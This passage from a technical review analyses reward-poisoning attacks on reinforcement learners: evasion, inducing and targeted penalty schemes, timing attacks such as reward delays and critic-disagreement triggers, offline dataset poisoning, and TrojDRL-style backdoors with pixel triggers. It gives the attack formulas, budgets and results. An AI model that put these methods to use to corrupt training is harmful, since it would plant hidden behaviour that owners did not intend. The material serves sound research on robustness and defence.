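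The *evasion* and *inducing* schemes both start from a randomly generated policy. Evasion lowers the reward whenever the agent takes the action that policy would take in that state, and inducing lowers it whenever the agent takes any other action. In tasks with continuous actions, two actions count as the same if they lie within a chosen radius of each other. In a task with two actions, the schemes are nearly equivalent, since avoiding one action means taking the other.

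A rough calculation for MountainCar shows how much the difference can matter. An underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. It has three possible actions and loses 1 point per step, and the episode stops after 200 steps. A good policy gets out in about 100 steps and scores −100. If it agrees with the random policy only by chance, inducing penalises about 67 of those steps. With the paper's penalty of 2.5, the good policy's score falls to about −267, worse than the −200 for following the random policy and never getting out. Evasion penalises only about 33 steps and leaves the good policy at −183, still the better choice. These numbers are crude because agreement with a real random policy may not be at chance level, but inducing was more efficient than evasion against dueling DQN on this task.

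The first version of the paper also tested giving the agent a bonus for following the random policy. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, this had no effect, however large the bonus was. A good policy lasts 500 steps and would match the random policy on about 250 of them by chance, while an agent that followed the random policy faithfully would soon drop the pole and collect far fewer bonuses. Penalties discourage long episodes, which collect more of them, and they reduced the best CartPole score to a very low level.

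### The tasks and the budgets

Xu and colleagues tested six algorithms. Dueling DQN and double dueling DQN learned four classic control tasks with discrete actions, and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO learned four simulated robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine. The corruption budget C/T ranged from 0.005 to 0.2. Each result is the average over ten runs of the best policy the agent found at any point. The attacker left the reward unchanged when a change would have exceeded a budget limit.

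Rewards differ enormously between these tasks, so a fixed Δ would be huge in one and trivial in another. The per-step bound is therefore a multiple of the spread between the best and worst returns, divided by the maximum episode length. A separate limit caps the total change within an episode. The table gives both limits relative to each task's reward range, calculated from the paper's settings.

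| Task | Training steps | Per-step bound ÷ reward range per step | Per-episode limit ÷ reward range per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 80,000 | 5 | 1 |
| LunarLander | 120,000 | 3.3 | 0.67 |
| MountainCar | 80,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Acrobot | 80,000 | 5 | 1.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 600,000 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| Walker2d | 600,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Swimmer | 600,000 | 6.7 | 0.67 |

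The last column should never exceed 1 under the paper's own rule, but it does on MountainCar and Acrobot. The per-step changes are also large in every case, at least three times the range of the average reward per step. The attacks are sparse, but an engineer who plotted individual rewards might well notice them.

### Why a few altered steps are enough

The evasion and inducing attacks save budget in the same way as the attacks of Rangi and colleagues. If Δ is large enough, the best policy under the false reward contains no penalised actions, so the attacker alters rewards only when the agent departs from that policy. Suppose an efficient learner is guaranteed to do so on at most 3% of steps, except in 2% of runs. Even if the attacker alters the reward on every step of those runs, it alters the reward on at most about 4.9% of steps on average.

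Xu and colleagues checked this on MountainCar by removing the budget limits and counting how many steps the attack altered in each training epoch. After the first few epochs, the agents rarely took an action that the attack would penalise. The argument holds for deep learners that lack a regret guarantee, at least on this small task.

Exploration forces the attacker to keep changing rewards however well the agent has learned. An agent that still makes 10% of its moves at random among three actions will trigger the inducing penalty on about 6.7% of steps and the evasion penalty on about 3.3%. An attacker with a budget of 1% of steps would run out long before the end of training. In HalfCheetah, that budget is 6,000 steps. The per-episode limit allows 150 full-sized changes in each 1,000-step episode, so the attacker needs at least 40 of the 600 episodes to use up the budget. After that, the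 agent may receive only true rewards for up to 93% of the run.

The most surprising part of the result is that this can still do lasting damage, partly because lowered values recover slowly, as in DQN. MountainCar adds to the problem because every step gives a reward of −1 until the car gets out. An agent that never gets out receives the same reward everywhere, so it gets no signal to change its policy. These attacks also begin at the first step, so off-policy learners have no data from before the attack in their replay buffers to protect them.

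The strongest results come from the first version of the paper, for attackers who had trained in the environment beforehand and then penalised the actions of the good policy they had found. With 4% of steps altered (3,200), dueling DQN never scored above −200 on MountainCar, and with 2% altered (1,600), double dueling DQN never scored above −500 on Acrobot. These are the lowest possible scores on the two tasks. These attackers don't know the victim's algorithm and trained their own policy with a different one, but they need access to the environment, which the strict black-box attacker lacks.

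### Where the attacks failed

Both selective schemes did more damage than random perturbation in most cases. The exception in the published version is dueling DQN on LunarLander, where Xu and colleagues attribute the result to their assumptions about the learner not holding. In the first version, the failures were instead evasion with a random policy against double dueling DQN on LunarLander, and inducing against PPO on Swimmer and double dueling DQN on Acrobot. A learner's apparent resistance may therefore depend as much on details of the set-up as on the algorithm.

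Neither scheme is always better. Inducing was more efficient against dueling DQN on MountainCar, but evasion was much more efficient against DDPG on HalfCheetah. The first version reports a similar reversal between penalties and bonuses on Acrobot and MountainCar, where penalties worked better against dueling DQN and bonuses worked better against double dueling DQN. The suggested reason is that double dueling DQN explores inferior actions more, which uses up a budget for penalties faster.

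An appendix gives exact scores for two weak attacks, each limited to 1% of steps. One is random perturbation, and the other reverses the sign of the true reward, with no limit on the size of the change.

| Task and learner | No attack | Random perturbation | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 | 7,463 |
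| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 | 7,603 |

Reversing the sign of the reward would do severe damage if it lasted, because the best policy under the false reward is the worst under the true one. But the attacker has to alter the reward at every step, including steps where the agent already behaves as badly as the attacker wants. On HalfCheetah, an attacker limited to 6,000 altered steps could use them up in six episodes. Xu and colleagues warn that a learner tested only against weak attacks like this one can look safer than it is.

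Random perturbation is weak on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah, where it lowered DDPG's score by 29% and TD3's by 20%. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the perturbation cannot have changed the best policy. The drop is probably due to noise, because adding 42 to the reward on 1% of steps adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2, while a good TD3 agent earns less than 10 per step. The table has no error bars, so some of the drop may also be chance variation between runs.

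The clearest results for PPO come from a comparison on Swimmer under the budget rules of an earlier attack by Sun and colleagues, which uses knowledge of the learner's algorithm. The comparison measured average reward per episode over all of training, not the performance of the best policy. This average was 30.07 without an attack, 25.49 under the earlier attack and 14.75 under evasion with a random policy. Two variants that penalised the actions of a policy learned beforehand reduced it to 7.08 and −2.16. The evasion attack took 136 seconds to compute, compared with 7,050 seconds for the earlier attack.

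### Steering the agent to a chosen policy

All of these attacks are untargeted. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the fixed false environment but gave the attacker a particular target policy π†. At each step, the perturbation is

δ_t = −Δ · d(a_t, π†(s_t))

where d is the distance between the agent's action and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With discrete actions, d is 1 for every non-target action, so this is the inducing scheme with a chosen policy in place of a random one. With continuous actions, the penalty grows steadily with distance. The agent therefore gets a hint of the right direction wherever it is, whereas a penalty that is the same everywhere outside a radius has no slope for it to follow. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", although it does not adapt to what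 the agent has learned.

They prove that, among all false rewards that change an action's reward by at most Δ times its distance from the target, this scheme gives the target policy the largest lead over any other policy. This is because it leaves the reward for target actions unchanged and lowers the reward for every other action by the maximum allowed.

Each target was a randomly generated policy, an expert policy or a policy of medium performance. The table shows the average distance between the agent's actions and the target actions over all of training, first without the attack and then with it. The only budget limit was Δ.

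| Task and learner | Δ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

The attack moved every learner towards its target, but by very different amounts. On Acrobot, the agent took the random policy's action on 98% of steps, while on Walker2d with an expert target it remained at 30% of the maximum distance from the target. Random targets were the easiest on all four tasks. In three of them, a random policy probably soon falls over or drops the pole, so the agent has to learn the target's actions in only a few states near the start. To imitate an expert, it has to stay upright and match the expert's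 actions in many more states. An expert target does not necessarily lower the agent's score, but Xu and Singh argue that it can still be malicious, because a policy may score well and behave in ways its owner does not want.

The attack's size depends on how the budget is defined. With discrete actions, the distance in the table is also the share of altered steps, so C/T was between 2% and 24%. With continuous actions, hardly any action matches the target exactly, so the attacker alters almost every reward, and the summed change can be very large. On Walker2d with an expert target, it averaged 9 per step, although the best policies there earn only about 5 per step. On Acrobot with a random target, the change averaged only 0.1 per step.

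Xu and Singh also tested attacks with a hard limit on the summed change, using double dueling DQN on MountainCar and TD3 on HalfCheetah. After the budget ran out, the agents stayed close to the target for a long time. They drifted away slowly late in training, but were still closer to it than unattacked agents. A "greedy" attack, which also adds a bonus of Δ for each target action, did much worse. On MountainCar it alters every reward by 3, and the largest budget averaged 0.3 per step, so it ran out after a tenth of the run. The agent then kept taking the target actions, no longer received the bonus and corrected its estimates. These results show, in full training runs, the difference between inflated and deflated values that follows from DQN's update rule.

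The journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), describes the attack as universally efficient against any efficient learning algorithm. This claim depends largely on the learner being able to learn the false task, which the 2023 paper assumes. The measured distances support the claim on the tasks tested, except when Δ was too small. The agents then behaved almost as if there were no attack, probably because the target was no longer the best policy.

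### Can these experiments rank the algorithm families?

At least one of these attacks succeeded against each of the six algorithms, so none of the three families is immune. The same results can't be used to rank the algorithms because of how the experiments were designed. The table from Xu and Singh has only one learner for each task. SAC ended further from its targets than double dueling DQN, but SAC was learning to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, while double dueling DQN was learning to swing up an arm. The first version of the study by Xu and colleagues includes only the two algorithms that learned each task best, so PPO appears only on Swimmer, and no task has both PPO and a DQN variant.

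The task also seems to matter more than the algorithm. Random perturbation reduced TD3's score by less than 1% on Hopper and by 20% on HalfCheetah. Implementation matters too. PPO learned Swimmer noticeably less well in the code used for the comparison with Sun and colleagues' attack than in the main experiments. Inducing works better than evasion on one task and worse on another, so a ranking under one scheme could reverse under the other.

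A weak learner can even look robust. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that perturb inputs rather than rewards, tested DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander and found that PPO scored better under several attacks than without one. PPO's policy was already close to a random baseline, so its scores had little room to fall, and small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise. The same could happen under reward poisoning if an agent never learned the task.

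Two other recent papers come closer to answering the question but don't settle it. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) trained PPO on HalfCheetah under several levels of reward perturbation, but its SAC experiment used a different disturbance, so its PPO and SAC results aren't comparable. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) ran one backdoor attack against both PPO and TD3. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against TD3 on all three robot tasks, more often than against PPO. The paper suggests this is because TD3 bootstraps, so the low value of a bad state passes directly to the action that led there, while PPO relies on noisier sampled returns. This explanation is somewhat oversimplified, since PPO usually bootstraps from its critic too. The result also may not carry over to false rewards, because the attack leaves rewards unchanged and alters what happens after an action.

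A fair test would run all the algorithms on the same tasks, tune each to a similar score without an attack, and report the loss relative to that score. It would also need several algorithms per family. *RobustRLlib* (2026), another benchmark, uses SAC as its off-policy reference and PPO as its on-policy one, but a gap between those two could come from SAC's entropy bonus rather than its replay buffer. It is harder to decide whether the algorithms should face the same penalty rule or the same corruption budget. Under the same penalty rule, a learner that explores more triggers more false rewards than a cautious one, which would make heavy exploration look like a weakness. Under the same budget, the attacker uses up its corruption sooner on that learner, so more of the training uses true rewards and heavy exploration could look like a defence.

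## Experiments on when in training the false rewards arrive

The attacks of Xu and colleagues begin at the first training step and stop only when the budget runs out. An attacker with a small budget might do more damage by saving it for the moments when a false reward changes the agent most. The timing of such an attack depends on what the agent has learned, so the attack is adaptive, like those of Zhang and colleagues on small tasks. Four groups have designed attacks around timing, but none compared the same attack, with equal budgets, early in training, late in training and throughout.

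### Sensitive moments and lasting damage

The chain shows why a learner's sensitivity varies during training. When a REINFORCE agent goes with probability p, a false change in the return for going changes the average update of the log-odds in proportion to p(1 − p). Converting the log-odds back into a probability multiplies the change by the same factor again. The same false reward therefore shifts p about 28 times as far when the agent is undecided (p = 0.5) as when it goes 95% of the time.

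Sun and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the *stability radius* of an update. It is the smallest perturbation of the batch that makes the next policy differ by more than a set amount κ from the policy that the true data would produce:

radius = smallest ε for which some perturbation of size at most ε gives max_s d(π′(· | s), π̃′(· | s)) > κ

Here π′ is the next policy under the true data, π̃′ is the next policy under the false data, and d is any measure of distance between two sets of action probabilities. For rewards, the size ε is the root-mean-square change per step. An update with a small radius is easy to corrupt.

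Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a perturbation below the radius can lower the expected return. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, it allows a loss of almost six times the largest advantage even when the two policies differ by at most 0.01 in every state.

A large immediate change in the policy also may not last. The table compares the same attack on the undecided agent and on the trained one. The attacker cuts the final reward in the chain by 0.5 for half as many updates as REINFORCE needs to get from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95 on true rewards. The comparison assumes small updates that follow the average gradient.

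| | Early attack | Late attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goes before the attack | 50% | 95% |
| Goes right after the attack | 12% | 90% |
| Rewards altered, relative to the late attack | 27% | 100% |

The agent attacked early and the agent attacked later need the same number of updates on true rewards to return to where they were, although the early attack looks far more harmful. At the end of a run of fixed length, both agents go equally often. The early attacker gets the same result by altering about a quarter as many rewards, because the agent soon stops going and rarely collects the reward to be falsified.

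Timing can change the final policy only if the learner has some feature that this example lacks. That feature could be a replay buffer or a neural network that becomes less able to learn as training goes on. In larger tasks, an early attack can also keep the agent away from states it would otherwise have explored.

### Corrupting the most sensitive updates

Sun and colleagues used the stability radius to design an attack called Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P). Its budget limits how many updates the attacker may corrupt. For each new batch, the attacker computes the policy the learner would reach with the true data. It then uses a critic it has trained on the true rewards to search for the perturbation within ε that would most reduce the next policy's return. Finally, it measures the average distance between the two possible next policies over the states in the batch.

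The attacker corrupts the batch only if this difference ranks high enough among all the differences measured so far. For example, with 60 corruptions left for the 500 remaining updates, the difference has to rank in the top 12%.

This rule works well if sensitivity fluctuates from one batch to the next, but poorly if sensitivity follows a steady trend. If sensitivity kept rising, every new batch would rank first, and the attacker would spend the whole budget on the first and least sensitive updates. If it kept falling, the attacker would save nearly all of the budget for the last updates, which would be the least sensitive. A comparison with random timing therefore tests whether picking out sensitive batches helps, but provides little evidence about whether to attack early or late.

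The experiments used four on-policy learners: PPO, a basic policy-gradient method similar to REINFORCE, and two other actor-critic methods, A2C and ACKTR. The five tasks ranged from CartPole to HalfCheetah, with ten runs each. PPO and the basic method trained for 1,000 episodes and updated on a batch of one episode at a time. The control for timing was a version of the attack that chose its perturbations in the same way and corrupted the same number of updates, but at random times.

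VA2C-P lowered the average reward more than this control did in almost all cases. This is the clearest evidence in the four studies that timing matters, because the two attacks differ only in when they act. The benefit of timing for false rewards alone is hard to quantify, because the paper plots the results without tabulating them and the tests also include attacks on states and actions.

The choice of false reward also mattered a great deal. Changing rewards in an arbitrary direction at random times often had little effect and sometimes even helped the learner. At least on Swimmer, choosing the false reward well mattered more than timing it well. In Xu and colleagues' comparison on that task, a fixed penalty scheme with no timing rule lowered PPO's average reward more than three times as much as VA2C-P did.

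VA2C-P also optimizes each attack only for the next update. In the chain, the attacker would therefore prefer to target the undecided agent because the immediate change is large, even though the final policy would be the same. Sun and colleagues show that choosing the best attack for each update does not necessarily produce the best plan for the whole run.

The main tests assume that the attacker can copy the learner's policy. In a second version, the attacker sees only the data and must train an imitation of the learner, which still requires knowing the learner's algorithm. This version did less damage but still worked. Sun and colleagues also tested their method on SAC by having the attacker change the batches drawn from the replay buffer. The attacker corrupted every update in that test, so the large drop in reward is not evidence about the effect of timing.

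### True rewards at the wrong step

Sarkar and colleagues studied timing on a much finer scale. Their attacker controls the scheduler, the part of a robot's software that decides which computation runs when. It can use the scheduler to delay rewards by up to eight steps or drop them, but it cannot invent rewards. The learner then pairs a true reward with the wrong state and action.

Delaying a reward of 1 amounts to a perturbation of −1 at the step where the agent earned it and +1 at a later step. The two cancel, so the total reward in the training logs stays the same unless the attacker drops some rewards. A check for rewards outside the normal range would also find nothing.

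In the chain, if late rewards carry over into the next episode, a delay of one step removes all information about the choice at s1. The final reward of 1, or the 0.6 for stopping, arrives after the first move of the next episode, whatever that move is. The moves from s2 and s3 receive the zeros that belong to the moves before them. Going and stopping therefore have the same value, and the agent cannot learn to distinguish them with more training.

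The experiments used a double dueling DQN on the Atari games Pong and Breakout. The planned attack was a Q-learning agent. It read the learner's Q-network and chose which stored reward to release so that the learner's next policy would rate poorly under the learner's current Q-values. The baselines released a stored reward at random or delayed every reward by the same number of steps.

When the attacker could release rewards in any order, all of these attacks prevented learning. The agent scored close to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible result, and close to zero in Breakout. The planned attack did no better than the baselines, which had already left almost no room for lower scores. This probably also explains why doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made little difference.

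Secure time stamps on the sensor data would reveal rewards that arrive out of order. Sarkar and colleagues therefore tested a second attack, in which the attacker can delay or drop rewards but must keep them in order. Under this attack, the agent scored about −20 in Pong, only one point better than under the first attack, and stayed far below its normal level in Breakout. This time the planned attack was clearly more effective than random shifting, and the gap grew during training. The time stamps help little because this check uses them only to verify order, so it misses rewards that arrive late but in order.

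Choosing the right reward to release at each step mattered more when the attacker wanted a particular behaviour than when it only wanted to stop a DQN from learning these games, which almost any disruption can do. The attacker tried to make the agent stay still in states where a well-trained network would move. The planned attack achieved this much more often than random or fixed delays, whose success rate stayed at chance level or fell. A simple rule also worked well: the attacker releases the highest stored reward when the agent prefers to stay still in one of those states, and the lowest when it does not.

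In one experiment, Sarkar and colleagues took a network that had already learned to play and continued its training under attack. Its score collapsed, even with random delays and even when the rewards kept their order. Learning a good policy from true rewards therefore doesn't protect a DQN from a later attack. Transitions with true rewards in the replay buffer might have slowed the collapse, but only if the buffer was still full of them when training resumed. The attack continued for the rest of the run, so the experiment does not show that a brief late attack would be enough.

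### Attacks triggered by exploration or performance

*Reward poisoning attacks in deep reinforcement learning based on exploration strategies* (Cai, Zhu and Hu, 2023) presents what Tashman and Cherkaoui describe as a white-box attack that changes the reward at steps with high exploration, most of which come early in training.

When an attack is tied to exploration, how early the false rewards arrive depends on the exploration schedule. In the 2013 DQN, Mnih and colleagues reduced the share of random moves from 100% to 10% over the first million of ten million frames. An attacker who altered the reward after every random move would make about 38% of the changes in the first tenth of training. An attacker who acted only while more than half of the moves were random would finish within the first 6% of training.

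Exploratory moves are attractive targets because the agent has little other evidence about them, and lowered value estimates recover slowly. But the attacker has fewer opportunities as the agent explores less.

An attacker can also corrupt rewards when the agent performs well. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), an earlier paper by Tashman and others, the attacker reverses the sign of the reward, or multiplies it by a factor below 1, whenever recent rewards exceed a threshold. A new agent seldom reaches the threshold, so most of the corruption should come later in training. The attack may then switch on and off, because true rewards return if performance falls below the threshold, and the agent can improve until the attack resumes.

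Shrinking rewards can mislead the agent even without reversing their sign. If a good action earns 4 during a good period and the factor is 0.5, the agent records 2. A mediocre action that earns 3 during a bad period keeps its full reward, so it looks better than the good one.

### Attacks triggered by disagreement between SAC's critics

Tashman and Cherkaoui use the gap between SAC's two critics to look for sensitive moments in training. They expect a false reward to have more effect when the gap is large, because they take a large gap as a sign that the agent is uncertain about the value of the current action and that its updates are especially sensitive.

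The test task is a radio link. The agent controls the power of a transmitter and a panel of reflecting elements that directs the signal around an obstacle, and its reward is the data rate. At each step, the attacker compares the gap between the critics' estimates for the current state and action with the last 200 gaps. If the current gap is in the top quarter, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward with probability p. In the main comparison, the amount was 1.5 and p was 0.5.

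Over ten runs, the disagreement attack lowered the data rate more than a periodic attack that changed every second reward, even though it changed fewer rewards. A quarter of the steps qualify for the disagreement attack and the attacker acts on half of them, so it alters about 12.5% of the rewards, compared with 50% for the periodic attack. The size of the periodic changes varied at random, however, so the total amount of change under the two attacks cannot be compared exactly.

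The two attackers also differ in which actions they penalise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. The periodic attacker acts on a fixed schedule, so on average it lowers the reward of every action by the same amount. This adds noise but does not change how the actions rank. The disagreement attacker penalises actions on which the critics disagree, which are likely to be those the agent has seldom tried.

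Suppose a familiar action earns 4 and an unfamiliar one earns 4.2. If the periodic attacker subtracts 1.5 half the time, the averages fall to 3.25 and 3.45, so the unfamiliar action is still better. If the disagreement attacker penalises only the unfamiliar action, also half the time, its average drops to 3.45 while the familiar action stays at 4. The agent then has a reason to stop exploring. The disagreement attack's advantage could therefore come entirely from which actions it penalises rather than when it acts. Altering a random 12.5% of steps would equalise the number of changes but leave this difference.

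The disagreement attack also did more damage than the exploration-triggered attack. Tashman and Cherkaoui attribute this to its persistence, since there are still suitable steps for it to alter after exploration has faded. They do not give the share of steps that the exploration-triggered attack altered, so it may simply have made fewer changes. The replay buffer held only 20,000 transitions. In a run much longer than 20,000 steps, false rewards from the beginning would have left the buffer well before the end, which also favours an attack that continues.

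Suitable steps keep appearing partly because the attacker compares each gap only with the previous 200. About a quarter of the steps therefore qualify at any stage, even if the critics' disagreement has become tiny. The experiment shows that corruption spread over the whole run can be effective, but not that SAC remains equally sensitive throughout.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the result applies to SAC in general. The agent's actions do not affect the radio channels that determine later rewards, so each decision could be treated separately, and how false values spread to earlier decisions hardly matters. The experimenters also set the discount factor to 1 in a task that never ends, so the sum of future rewards is generally not finite, and the critics' estimates can drift even without an attack.

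### Early, late or throughout

Sun, Cai, Tashman and their co-authors all assume that a false reward does the most damage when the learner is most sensitive, but they differ on when that is. For the on-policy learners it varies from batch to batch, for SAC it recurs whenever the critics disagree, and for an attack based on exploration it comes mainly at the start of training. The experiments support the shared assumption better than they support any of these specific timings, because each attack was tested on its own tasks, all of them small simulations, and the attack rules partly determine when the attackers act.

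The attackers also have to read the learner's policy, exploration or critics during training, access that many real attackers would lack. Randomly delaying rewards is an exception, since it ruined DQN's play and required no knowledge of the network.

Whether an early or a late attack counts as more harmful also depends on the measure of success. Xu and colleagues measure the best policy the agent finds at any time, so a late attack achieves nothing if the agent has already found a good one. If the engineers deploy the final policy instead, a late attack is attractive because it leaves the agent little time to recover. Sun and colleagues use the average reward per episode, which favours early attacks whose damage persists.

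In Xu and Singh's experiments, DQN and TD3 agents drifted away from the attacker's target policy only slowly after the attack budget ran out, which is the most direct evidence that early corruption can persist. One reason to expect this in off-policy learning is that a buffer that keeps every transition replays early rewards far more often than late ones.

The network itself may add to the effect. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that deep agents rely too heavily on early experience and neglect useful evidence that comes later. They attribute this to overfitting while the dataset is still small. Periodically resetting part of the agent improved its performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a related problem in agents that learn from images.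 If the critic lost much of its plasticity (its ability to learn from new data) early in training, later measures to preserve plasticity could not restore the agent's performance.

Neither paper used false rewards, so the link to poisoning is an inference. If it holds, an agent given true rewards after an early attack might be unable to learn fully from them. Adding a large offset to every reward could be especially harmful. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on targets with a large offset caused particularly severe plasticity loss. In a continuing task, such an attack would leave the best policy unchanged but make the network less able to learn it.

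In their own experiments, which come closer to corrupted training, Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on three simulated tasks with noise in the observations or actions, but not in the rewards. Noise that averages to zero should do little lasting harm if the learner weighs all its data equally, but a network that overfits to early data gives the first errors too much weight. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. On the two harder tasks, resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped, and its relative advantage grew as observation noise increased. They did not verify the mechanism directly, and in the hardest settings unstable value estimates were the main cause of failure.

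Resets could also help explain why the effects of early false rewards persist. Resetting the network and training it again on true rewards should remove the damage if it is in the network's weights, but the new network will learn the false rewards again if they are still in the replay buffer.

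## Experiments on recorded data and on hidden triggers

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without acting in the environment during training. The dataset works like a replay buffer that never discards anything, so a false reward stays in use throughout training. The attacker must make every change before the first update, so it cannot react to what the agent has learned, but it can study the whole dataset and plan the changes together.

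Attacks on online and offline training also require different amounts of manipulation. Online, an attacker who penalises a good action has to change almost no further rewards once the agent stops taking it. Offline, the records of that action stay in the dataset even if the agent comes to avoid it, so the attacker has to falsify enough of them to outweigh the true ones.

### The cheapest change to a batch of rewards

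Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, looked for the smallest change to recorded rewards that makes a learner adopt a chosen policy π†. Their learner first estimates the transition probabilities and the average reward of each action from the data, then computes the best policy for those estimates. The attacker knows the data and the method. If r⁰ stands for the recorded rewards, r for the false ones and R̂(s, a) for the average false reward of an action, the attacker solves this problem:

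minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, π†(s′))] for every state and action

Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every non-target action a

The first constraint gives the value of each action if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The second makes the target action the best one by a margin ε. This is Huang and Zhu's condition with a margin, applied to averages from a dataset. The problem is again convex, and it always has a solution if the rewards are unbounded. Every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the attacker can choose Q-values that satisfy the margin and compute the rewards from them.

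Let g be the largest lead that the attacker has to overturn in any state, plus ε. Ma and colleagues prove that if the attacker minimises its largest single change, that change lies between (1 − γ)g/2 and (1 + γ)g/2. The same two factors appear in the thresholds for online Q-learning. If the attacker minimises the sum of its changes instead, the upper bound grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

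Suppose a dataset from the chain holds 1,000 trips to the end and 10 stops. The attacker can make the learner stop by raising the reward in each of the 10 stop records by slightly more than 0.21, or about 2.1 in total. This alters 0.3% of the 3,010 records. Lowering the reward for the first move of all 1,000 trips by the same amount would have the same effect but require a hundred times as much total change. Rarely recorded actions need less total change because their estimated values depend on so few rewards.

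Ma and colleagues measured the size of the rewards, and of the changes to them, as the square root of the summed squares. In one grid with a single record for each state and action, a change of size 2.64 moved the agent to a different route, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. In a second grid, where the attacker wanted the agent to walk to a more distant goal, the change had size 0.38 and the original rewards had size 11.09. The attack raised rewards along the new route and lowered them along the old one, with larger changes near the start.

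The second victim was a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It learned to steer a simulated vehicle from 400 steps of random driving. Changing the rewards by an amount of size 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the rewards themselves, made it learn the attacker's policy exactly and drive to a point one unit away from the intended destination. Such a small change may have been enough because the two policies respond to position and speed almost identically and differ mainly in where the vehicle comes to rest. The learner's structure also limits the attacker to target policies that are optimal for some quadratic cost. Neither victim uses a neural network, so these results give little evidence of how large a change would be needed to attack deep offline learners.

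### Pessimism about rarely seen actions

An offline agent cannot correct an overestimated value by trying the action, so it may choose an action that never appears in the data.

Offline methods are pessimistic about actions that are rare or missing in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the Q-values of missing actions, and TD3+BC adds a term to TD3's actor loss that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions.

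This pessimism makes good behaviour harder to suppress when it is common in the data and easier when it is rare. Suppose the learner subtracts 0.2/√n from the reward of any move recorded n times. If the dataset holds 1,000 trips and 10 stops, the rare action "stop" looks worse than before, so the attacker has to raise its reward by 0.26 instead of 0.21. If it holds 10 trips and 1,000 stops, the good action is rare and the learner already undervalues it, so the attacker only has to lower the reward for the first move by 0.045.

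If the data contained no stops, a fully pessimistic learner would go no matter how far the attacker lowered the final reward. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) build their attack around this limit in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that any good offline algorithm finds nearly the best policy among those that the data cover well. Under this assumption, the attacker cannot make the agent do worse than the worst of these policies, but it may be able to make that policy look best.

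Their *policy contrast attack* looks for good and bad policies that the dataset covers and constructs a false reward function that reverses their order. The attacker does not know the algorithm or see the training, and must limit both the largest change to any reward and the summed change. Under the assumption above, the attack is certain to work if some bad policy beats every good one under the false rewards by more than δ, the amount by which the learner may fall short of the best covered policy. With δ = 0.05 in the chain, the attacker would have to lower the final reward by 0.32 instead of 0.26.

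Xu, Gumaste and Singh tested the attack with several leading offline algorithms on datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and report that it was efficient in most cases. The damage probably depends on how strongly an algorithm imitates the data, because an agent that only imitates ignores rewards. Unlike an online attacker, an offline attacker cannot keep the agent from seeing good behaviour, but the agent can still learn from the false rewards to avoid that behaviour.

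The attack was also much more efficient than the one that earlier studies of robust offline learning had used, which reverses the sign of randomly chosen rewards. Simple arithmetic shows why random reversals are weak. If the attacker reverses 30% of all rewards, the average reward of every action shrinks to 40% of its true value, which does not change which policy is best. An algorithm that withstands random reversals has therefore mostly shown that it tolerates noise and a change of scale. (Recorded human preferences for training language models are open to poisoning too.)

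### False rewards behind a trigger

A backdoor attack aims to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged unless a trigger appears. The attacker adds the trigger to some inputs and falsifies their rewards. In the chain, if the trigger is a small mark on the image of s1, the network receives different inputs with and without the mark, so it can learn to stop at one and go at the other. Most of these attacks alter observations as well as rewards, so they are not pure reward poisoning.

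*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors in agents that learned six Atari games with an advantage actor-critic method. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in a corner of the screen. On frames with the patch, the attacker gave a reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, both within the normal range. The penalty is necessary because, if every action earned +1, the critic would learn to predict that reward and the target action would have no advantage over the others.

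Marking 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%) was enough for the targeted attacks. The trained agents chose the target action on 99% to 100% of marked frames. In Breakout, an agent whose attacker had changed only observations and rewards lost a life after 26 marked frames on average, while a clean agent lasted 723. Without the mark, the attacked agent lasted 621 frames and the clean agent lasted 613. An untargeted version, which taught the agent to act randomly when it saw the mark, needed more marked frames.

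### Why fixed rewards can fail

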